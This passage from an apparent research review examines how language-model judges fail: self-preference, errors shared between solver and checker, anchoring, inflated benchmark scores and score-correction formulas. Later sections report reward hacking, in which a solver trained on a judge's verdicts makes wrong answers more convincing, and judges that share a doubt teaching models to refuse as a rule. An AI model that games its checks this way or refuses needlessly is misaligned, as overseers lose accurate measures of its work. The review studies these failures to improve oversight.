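Simply telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the insecure code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. This may be consistent with the results of Chae and colleagues, whose labels also moved scores by only a small part of the scale.

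The bias did not appear in every test. On a set of fixed essays, seven of the ten models rated essays more harshly on average when they appeared as the model's own, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B. Some of the fixed computer-use scenarios did produce the bias, although the models had not written the actions in them. The near-perfect baseline for code is far better than most verifiers achieve, so the drop could be a different size on work that is harder to judge.

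When Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the insecure code, larger budgets did not consistently reduce or increase the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning helped judges reject their own wrong answers, but that experiment measured whether a judge could overcome a mistake. More reasoning may help a model find an error without removing the effect of seeing the work in its own turn of the conversation.

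### Whether this is deference, and what removes it

When a model accepts its own mistake because it would make the same mistake again, this is a shared error in which the solver and the checker are the same model. Most self-preference is not deference as defined here. When authorship is hidden, the judge has no known author to defer to.

Self-attribution comes closer to deference, because the rating depends on where the work seems to have come from, even when the work and the evidence stay the same. But that source is the model's own earlier turn, so the effect is more like a person's reluctance to abandon a decision than like trust in an expert.

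A fresh context is the obvious remedy for self-attribution, since the more accurate baseline in Khullar and colleagues' experiments used one. It takes somewhat more computation, because the system can't reuse what it already computed for the earlier conversation. Developers who keep the review in the same conversation should at least test it on work that the model has just produced. A test on stored examples from other models could produce the 99% figure and miss the problem.

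A fresh context doesn't remove the other two kinds of self-preference. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' study favoured their own answers even when names were hidden and there was no earlier conversation. A model that misunderstands a question can also misunderstand it again in a new session.

Using a different model to check an answer removes any preference for the checker's own text, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that judges also favour models from their own family. But the new checker must also be able to recognize the right answer. Many of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested chose other models' wrong answers about as often as their own, so replacing one such judge with another would remove little of the error.

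## Shared errors between the checking model and the model it checks

Using a different checking model doesn't help when that model makes the same errors as the model it checks, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used each judge model's own answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. The judge never saw the answers it was grading, so it could not defer to them. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because the key rewarded any wrong answer that the judge had also chosen. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for correctly answering questions that the judge had got wrong.

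When two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. On 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies, so using a checking model from a different developer does not guarantee different errors. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

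### How overlap reduces the benefit of a second model

Suppose a solver answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 700 right. A checker answers the same questions on its own, gets 800 right, and accepts the solver's answer whenever their answers match. In the table, both accuracies stay fixed and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| | Independent errors | Partial overlap | Full overlap |
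|---|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| Same wrong answer, so accepted | 20 | 72 | 200 |
| Right answers accepted | 560 | 620 | 700 |
| False acceptance rate | 7% | 24% | 67% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| Verifier gain (points) | 27 | 20 | 8 |

With independent errors, filtering raises accuracy from 70% to 97%. With full overlap, it raises accuracy only to 78%, even though the checker solves the problems just as well. The checker in the last column also accepts two-thirds of wrong answers and rejects no right ones. It compares answers mechanically, with no trust in the solver involved, yet its error rates look like those of a checker that trusts the solver to an extreme degree.

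### Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement

Raw agreement is a poor measure of overlap, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA) to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

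Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with k options:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong, where two models picking at random from the k − 1 wrong options would pick the same one once in every k − 1 cases on average.

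For the solver and checker in the table, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.58. With partial overlap, they agree on 620 right answers and 72 wrong ones, so observed agreement is 0.692 and CAPA is (0.692 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.27. CAPA is zero for independent errors and 0.76 for full overlap. It can't reach 1 because models with different accuracies must sometimes disagree.

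This calculation uses only each model's chosen answer, while the full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option. Observed agreement becomes the chance that answers drawn from the two sets of probabilities match, and accuracy becomes the average probability on the right option. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options then count as agreeing about half the time instead of disagreeing completely. However, two identical models can score zero if both are evenly split between two options on every question.

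CAPA also assumes that independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, but one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating, for each question, how often other models' wrong answers coincide, and counting only the agreement beyond that. This baseline is better for finding out whether two models are unusually alike. Predictions of which errors a checker will miss should also count agreement on the tempting options, because an error that most models make still gets past the checker.

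### Judges give higher scores to similar models

*Great Models Think Alike* used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong. The similarity scores came from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could reflect accuracy, since a capable judge tends to resemble other capable models. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B and generally higher for small judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet Llama 3.1 70B was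 more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for familiar reasoning or wording, because the judges read the answers they were marking. According to the paper, the results show a correlation but do not establish a cause. Testing the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

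### Whether better models make more similar errors

The same paper sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the increase. The paper dates from February 2025, so its models are now old. It compared stronger models with weaker ones instead of following models over time.

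*Agreement Overstates Evidence* provides newer evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each chose the better of two responses on 400 test items. They were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker open models. All three were wrong on the same item 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The errors of judges from different frontier developers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

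The paper converts such correlations into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three frontier judges, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. This measures how much independent information their votes provide about an average error rate, but it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

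Errors in the answer key could account for much of the correlation between the frontier judges' errors. When judges are more than 90% accurate, a few wrong labels cause a large share of their apparent mistakes, and good judges will all be marked wrong on those items. By a rough calculation, if 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with fully independent errors would appear about 92% accurate and show a correlation of about 0.45. In the paper's own test, randomly changing labels barely moved the correlation, but that test used the weaker open models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

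A similar doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared language models with another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge, and the errors stayed correlated when the researchers used each vendor's more capable model. The paper includes shared training and overly literal reading among the possible causes, but also unstated scoring conventions and disagreement among the human raters, which would make sound verdicts look like shared mistakes. The evidence that stronger models share more errors is therefore best on questions with a checkable answer, which also provided the earliest evidence.

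### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues measured how much these similarities weaken verification in practice. They used 37 models from seven families, counting a model's original version and its further-trained version as separate families. Verifier gain is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. It represents the improvement a developer would get by having the solver retry until the verifier accepted an answer. In tests of 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and more closely at ten attempts than at three.

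Checking other models in the same family helped somewhat more than self-checking but less than checking across families. Better solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones did, but they were more useful for checking models from other families.

Reasoning training, which rewards models for reaching correct answers, widened the difference between the verifier gain from checking other model families and the gain from self-checking. It raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by an average of 8 percentage points and of the Qwen3 models by 35. When the trained models checked their own answers, they rejected fewer right ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. Their gain from checking other families rose, especially for Qwen3.

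Lu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 and DeepSeek already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If Qwen3 and DeepSeek do check as they solve, the errors left in their finished solutions are mostly ones that those checks missed, and the same checks would miss them again.

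Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A verifier can add at most 10 points to the accuracy of a solver that is right 90% of the time, but up to 50 points if the solver is right half the time. Training makes a model a better solver, so there is less room for improvement when it checks itself, but not when it checks models from other families. The higher false acceptance rate is stronger evidence of a shared weakness, but it isn't conclusive, because *Variation in Verification* found that better solvers' mistakes are harder for any verifier to catch.

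The study's measure of similarity also doesn't show why verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. It compares the text of two models' solutions, not their errors, so the verifiers may have shared the solvers' mistakes or may have been more likely to accept reasoning in a style like their own.

### Wrong answers that convince judges from other families

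*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) says that answers one judge wrongly accepts also fool judges from other model families. It cites an experiment on school mathematics problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). The solver, Qwen3-4B, had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, so only about 20% of its answers were right. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers that it had accepted when judging its own work. Its accuracy did not improve, but its wrong answers became more convincing, including to judges not used in the training.

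| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the solver's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

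The source supports the claim, at least for small open models and a solver that was deliberately held back. But the panel failed partly because each judge was lenient on its own. If the three judges had decided independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it. They actually accepted 44% and 55%, so their tendency to accept the same wrong answers added about 20 percentage points before training and 8 after.

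Zhou found a similar overlap in judges' errors on computer programs written by an untrained solver. Three judges all accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their verdicts were independent. Two of the judges were Qwen models, so this result is weaker evidence about models from different families.

Judges can accept the same wrong answer without being prone to the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the mathematics problems on its own. If it had judged answers by solving each problem independently and accepting only matches, it could have accepted a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate could not have exceeded its own error rate of about 7%. But when told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain, it accepted 72% of the trained solver's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing,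 it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate answer. Most of these acceptances were therefore due to anchoring rather than shared error.

That conclusion depends on the judge having an equal chance to solve the problem in both conditions. Zhou describes the two prompts as differing only in whether the judge commits to an answer first. But in a later version of the experiment with a Gemma solver, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the verifier that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048. Some of the improvement in that version may have come from the extra room to reason.

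Having the checker commit to its own answer first also fails when the checker cannot do the task. In another test, each judge chose among 16 programs per problem, and Zhou measured how far the judge's approval rate for the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate. Making the judge work out its own solution first cut this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

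### Separating shared error from deference

An experimenter can distinguish deference from shared errors by running two tests on wrong answers that a checker has accepted. The first test removes any claim that the answer is right or verified. The second also hides the answer and has the checker solve the problem itself.

| Why the checker accepted | With the claim removed | With the answer hidden |
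|---|---|---|
| Deference to the claim | Rejects the answer | Reaches the right answer |
| Anchoring on the answer | Still accepts it | Reaches the right answer |
| Shared error | Still accepts it | Makes the same mistake |

If a checker approves a wrong answer but reaches a different wrong answer when working alone, the reason for its approval is uncertain. The answer it saw may have swayed it, or it may accept anything it can't refute.

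Brown and colleagues' results with false expert notes meet the first test for deference, because the study counted only judges that had reached the right verdict without the note. Zhou's mathematics results meet the second test for anchoring, though the doubt about room to reason remains.

The best evidence for shared error among ordinary verifiers is the medical-image experiment described earlier, in which models usually gave the same or a compatible wrong answer when the candidate was hidden. Zhou's limit is little help in such cases because it allows a high false acceptance rate, even without anchoring, when a checker can solve few of the problems.

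Shared error is also the only explanation when no part of the procedure allows one model to defer to another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used such a procedure when it took judges' answers as the answer key. Chauhan and colleagues did too when they ran a solver's own code to produce an answer key, and the key repeated a misreading they had planted in the solver.

The other studies in this section (*Great Models Think Alike*, Lu and colleagues, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) show that similar models fail together or rate each other generously, but none of them removed a claim or hid the answer to find out why. No study described here applied both tests to the same accepted errors. Doing so would show whether claims matter most when the checker is already inclined toward the same mistake. If so, deference and shared error would both contribute to a single wrong verdict.

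## What wrong acceptances do to revision loops, benchmarks and training

The damage from a wrong acceptance depends on how the system uses the verdict, whether the cause is deference, anchoring or a shared error. A revision loop ends without correcting the answer, a benchmark scores the wrong answer as correct, and a training run rewards the solver for producing it.

### Revision loops

In a revision loop, the solver writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and the solver tries again with the comments in its prompt. The loop ends when the critic accepts an answer or the rounds run out.

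In the earlier example, the solver gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. In the first round, the checker accepts 210 of the 300 wrong answers, so they are never revised. Only 125 answers go back for revision, and 35 of those were right. If each new attempt is as likely to be right as the first, the loop can never get more than 76% of the answers right, the same as filtering alone. A checker that made no mistakes would bring the total close to 100%.

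Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared these two kinds of checker in practice. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was the solver on four tasks:

- The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24.
- Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network, so that no two linked points match.
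- Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. It uses STRIPS, a standard way of describing planning problems in which each action has conditions and effects.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

The critic was either GPT-4 itself or a *sound verifier*, a program whose verdicts are always correct. Each loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and the solver saw all its earlier attempts and the comments on them. In another condition, the solver made up to 25 fresh attempts with no comments, and the sound verifier stopped it at the first correct answer. The table shows the share of the 100 problems solved in each condition.

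| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as critic | Sound verifier, right-or-wrong verdict only | Sound verifier, first error named | Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

The sound verifier improved the results on every task. Self-critique improved them on Blocksworld and worsened them on the other three tasks, although only the drop on graph colouring is too large to be due to chance.

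Wrong acceptances did not cause that drop. GPT-4 accepted only 6.5% of wrong colourings, but it also accepted only 4% of right ones, so its verdicts contained almost no information. On Mystery Blocksworld it accepted only 3% of right plans.

Needless rejections alone should not have lowered the score either. The system kept the last attempt when the rounds ran out, so accuracy would have stayed near 16% if that attempt had been as good as the first. The later attempts were worse, and a likely reason is that GPT-4's comments often cited links that did not exist in the network and missed the real violations.

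Stechly and colleagues conclude that the feedback's content mattered little, because new attempts without comments did about as well. The results on three of the tasks fit that conclusion, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. Choosing the most common of 15 answers barely improved on a single answer, so the extra attempts helped only when a reliable checker selected among them.

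### When self-critique works

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues got much better results on similar problems in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5% when it criticized its own plans, close to the 91.5% it reached with a sound verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 90% and GPT-4o from 43% to 64%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

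The models were newer than GPT-4, but the instructions also made a large difference. For each action in the plan, the critic had to look up the action's conditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. On 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, these instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. With instructions only to verify the plan using step-by-step reasoning, accuracy ended at 57.5%.

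The number of model calls helps to explain the difference. If the critic accepted every first plan, 1,000 problems would take 2,000 calls, one to write each plan and one to check it. The loop made 3,400 calls with the short prompt and 6,100 with the full one, so the short prompt probably ended many searches too early. Even in the best versions of the loop, wrong acceptances were the most common error, and the critic rarely rejected a right plan. Wrong acceptances were the main obstacle here, unlike in the GPT-4 experiments.

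Results are also mixed beyond planning. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares results on arithmetic, common sense, planning and programming. Self-correction without outside help often made results worse, while external or stronger feedback improved every result listed. Some of that feedback came from a rule that stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right, which a deployed system could not do. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement with external feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

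None of the models in the two planning studies had the training in long reasoning that is now common. The evidence on models with that training is thinner and comes mostly from small ones. In the program-selection test by Zhou described earlier, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length to write programs and then chose among its own programs, without comments or revision. With one program per problem, the model approved about 47% of its choices, and 27% passed the hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, it approved about 88%, and 29% passed. The extra attempts gave the model more chances to find a program it would accept, but its choices were correct almost no more often.

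As described earlier, Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made models accept more of their own wrong answers. In the five-turn loop on medical images, most answers that were wrong at the start were also wrong at the end, with the verifier's approval.

### Inflated benchmark scores

A revision loop gives the solver a chance to replace a bad answer, but a benchmark only adds up the verdicts, so each wrong acceptance raises the score.

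*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a task with no answer key. Fourteen models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and the same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across those six models, and about 7.5% of all the labelled comments were invalid.

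Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges. Overall accuracy hides this weakness, because a judge that accepted every comment would be right more than 92% of the time. A model's position in a public ranking based on human preferences did not predict how well it caught invalid comments.

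A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 1.2, nearly the same as the checker in the 1,000-answer example. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of valid ones. Its d′ is also about 1.1, but its criterion is 0.4. By this rough calculation, it was stricter than the typical judge but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

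Over-acceptance also makes models look closer in quality than they are. Of GPT-4's comments, 86.5% were valid, compared with 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's, a difference of 8.9 points. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones would score them at 93.2% and 95.0%, a difference of 1.9 points before rounding, which is easy to mistake for noise.

### Voting and vetoes

Jain and colleagues first combined the 14 judges by majority vote, counting a comment as valid if at least eight judges voted for it. They compared each method's estimate of a model's validity rate with the experts' figure. The largest error for any single judge was 17.6 points, and majority voting only reduced it to 14.8.

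Much of this error had little to do with leniency. The single judge underestimated Qwen Coder Plus by 17.6 points, putting it at 75.2% when the experts' figure was 92.8%. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing because judges had not followed the required format, and majority voting counted a missing verdict against the comment. After the researchers recovered most of them, the largest error from majority voting fell to 4.8 points.

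A *minority veto* marks a comment invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The rule reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and was hardly affected by missing verdicts. Finding the best threshold still requires some human-labelled data.

The veto estimates the overall share of valid comments well, even though it rejects only 30.9% of the invalid ones, compared with 19.2% for majority voting. It also rejects 4.5% of the valid ones. When 92.5% of comments are valid, it wrongly accepts about 5.2% of all comments and wrongly rejects about 4.2%, so the errors nearly cancel out. If only half the comments were valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of 82%. A veto threshold that works for good models can therefore greatly overestimate the share of valid comments from poor ones.

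### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Instead of relying on errors to cancel out, an evaluator can measure the judge's error rates and adjust the score. Write p for the true share of right answers, t for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f for its false acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so the total share it accepts is:

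a = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

or, in words, true share = (accepted share − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate). In the 1,000-answer example, where the checker accepts 87.5% of all answers, the correction gives (0.875 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.175 / 0.25, which is 70%, the solver's true accuracy.

The division makes the corrected score less precise because, here, it multiplies any random error in the accepted share by four. Even if the evaluator knew both rates exactly, the corrected score from 1,000 answers would have a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 3 points if people marked the same answers without error. Mistakes in the rates also distort the corrected score. If the evaluator took the false acceptance rate to be 65% instead of 70%, the corrected score would be 75%. When a judge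 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

Jain and colleagues extended this idea to all 14 judges at once. Their regression predicts the share of each model's comments that each judge should accept:

predicted share = gᵢtⱼ + (1 − gᵢ)fⱼ

Here gᵢ is the true share of valid comments from model i, and tⱼ and fⱼ are the two acceptance rates of judge j. The 14 models and 14 judges give 196 observed shares, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns. The verdicts alone cannot determine these unknowns, because good comments and lenient judges both produce high acceptance. The researchers therefore penalized estimates that departed from the human labels, most heavily for how often each judge caught invalid comments.

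With no labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model were enough to match the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the largest error on the remaining model to 1.2 points.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks. With five models used for calibration, only one was left to test, so the "maximum" is the error on a single model, averaged over the six possible choices, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors. Five of the six models also had similar validity rates, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model's rate equaled the average of the other five, without any judge, would have been off by about 2.3 points on average. The regression did better, but models of more varied quality would be a harder test.

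### When error rates differ between models

Both the simple correction and the regression assume that a judge has the same error rates for every model. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that a judge's ability to catch a mistake may depend on which model made it.

Suppose an evaluator measures the judge's rates on model A, the solver in the example, and then uses them to correct model B's score. Model B is less accurate, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge accepts 85% of them.

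| | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 85% | 91% | 84% |

Model B is 10 points worse than model A but scores 14 points higher after the correction. The raw scores already put B ahead by 3.5 points, and the correction multiplied that gap by four.

Real differences can be much larger than the 15 points assumed here. In the experiments on solver strength described earlier, one verifier's false acceptance rate was 51 points higher for a strong solver than for a weak one. Judges also score models similar to themselves more generously. An evaluator who ranks models should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, using a labeled sample of that model's answers.

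The sample also has to resemble the full test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge's verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time with the same prompt on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Anthropic's index of research automation

The same questions apply when a company uses models to measure its own work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The ratings draw on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic says in its post on the index that it used its own models to make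 the ratings.

By the correction formula, the true share of work that Claude led would be about 18% if the raters recognized all of that work but also assigned 10% of the remaining work to that level. A constant error of that size cannot explain the growth, because it would also have pushed February's figure to at least 10%. Rater error could explain the growth only if the raters became more generous over time, perhaps because a newer model did the rating or because Claude wrote more of the records.

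Outside evaluators could settle this by rating a sample of the same work themselves and measuring how often the models' ratings differ from theirs. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators with access to internal data comparable to that of its employees.

### Judges as training rewards

Scoring a solver on a benchmark doesn't change the solver, but using a judge's verdicts as its training reward does. The solver learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, which can change the judge's error rates.

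*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random noise

The noise tends to average out over many examples, but the bias favours the same features each time. The solver can therefore raise its score by adding those features without improving its answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

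In Zhou's experiment on school mathematics, described earlier, two rounds of training on the model's own verdicts raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a five-round run, acceptance stayed near 90% without any clear gain in accuracy.

To check that the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. Accuracy then rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's score and the truth did not widen.

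Correcting the score with error rates measured before training would not have revealed the problem. The judge initially accepted 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones. Using those rates to correct the score after training gives an accuracy of more than 90%, but the true accuracy was 20%. The corrected figure is too high because training had raised the judge's false acceptance rate.

The solver's accuracy limits how much a score can be inflated:

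inflation = (share wrong × false acceptance rate) − (share right × false rejection rate)

Inflation therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. That share was about 80% when the solver's reasoning was restricted. When the solver could reason at length, it got 84% right, and inflation after training was only 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Inflation can be small simply because the solver makes few mistakes, and it may grow when the solver moves to harder problems.

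The outcome also varied between runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, without any clear change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

### Which weaknesses the solver learns

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the solver sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Testing a judge on a fixed set of flawed answers therefore does not show which of its weaknesses training will exploit. The paper cites earlier work in which one judge failed many such tests but was not exploited during training, while a more accurate judge built from it was. A developer needs to know both what the judge accepts and what the solver tends to write. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that judges used for mathematics without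 special training are easy to exploit.

Adding more judges to the reward may not help. Zhou trained a solver to satisfy three judges from different families at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in the training, went from accepting 56% of them to 85%.

A judge that is too strict can also distort training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when judges share a mild doubt about some kind of answer, the model they train can learn to refuse to answer as a rule. Using a panel of judges doesn't remove the doubt, because the judges share it. The paper also cites evidence that a verifier's false rejections slow learning.

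Zhou prevented the inflation by having the judge solve each problem without seeing the solver's answer and reward only answers that matched its own. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Removing the wrong rewards left the solver's accuracy about the same. The method works only if the judge can solve the problems and a program can compare the answers exactly.

Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no single correct answer to check against. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge also limits progress on these tasks, because the solver stops learning once the judge cannot tell its better answers from its worse ones. They retrained the judge alongside the solver, using pairs of answers ranked by how the models had produced them. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranked above one written in a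 single attempt. Because the judge's own scores did not decide the ranking, its existing preferences did not feed back into its training. Performance kept improving for at least ten rounds, while two other self-training methods got worse after two. The approach still depends on the assumed ranking being right, and an answer built from subtasks can be longer and more thorough while containing the same mistake.

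## Checking procedures that force a search for errors

A developer can make a lenient checker catch more errors by changing its task, without retraining the solver. Earlier sections covered hiding the candidate answer, warning against deference and supplying a rubric. The developer can also require the checker to look for faults and report where they are.

### Asking what is wrong

A model can answer "Is this right?" with one word after a shallow reading, but to answer "What is wrong here?" it has to name a fault and where it occurs. However, the second question also implies that a fault exists, so a model that accepts the premise may invent one.

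Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short Python programs. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest also asked for a corrected program whenever the answer was no. On the largest set of programs, the fullest prompt cut the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 (36%) to 451 (88%).

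Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less. On another set, its false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to 0.6% and its false rejection rate rose from 26% to 36%. By a rough calculation, most of that change came from the model becoming stricter (the signal detection criterion, c, fell from −0.7 to −1.1). Mistral Small became more lenient on two of the three sets when it had to explain its verdict.

The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the extra rejections probably came from the request for an explanation rather than from writing one. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail, and in 14% they relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

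*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) points out that Jin and Chen asked for the fix in the same reply as the verdict, so the output format may explain the effect they found. Its own experiment kept the current task identical and varied only the earlier context. An earlier, finished exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different item made verifiers more lenient.

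A more specific prompt can improve detection without making the checker stricter. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), listing the types of error to look for raised the detection rate for omissions by 48 percentage points over a generic prompt, with no extra false alarms on sound reasoning. Contradictions and invented facts were easy to catch with either prompt. But whoever writes the prompt must already suspect the kind of error the solver will make.

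*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared how a small Qwen model graded proofs under different prompts. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a strict prompt from a Gemini-based olympiad agent, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the strict prompt removed about 86% of the false acceptances.

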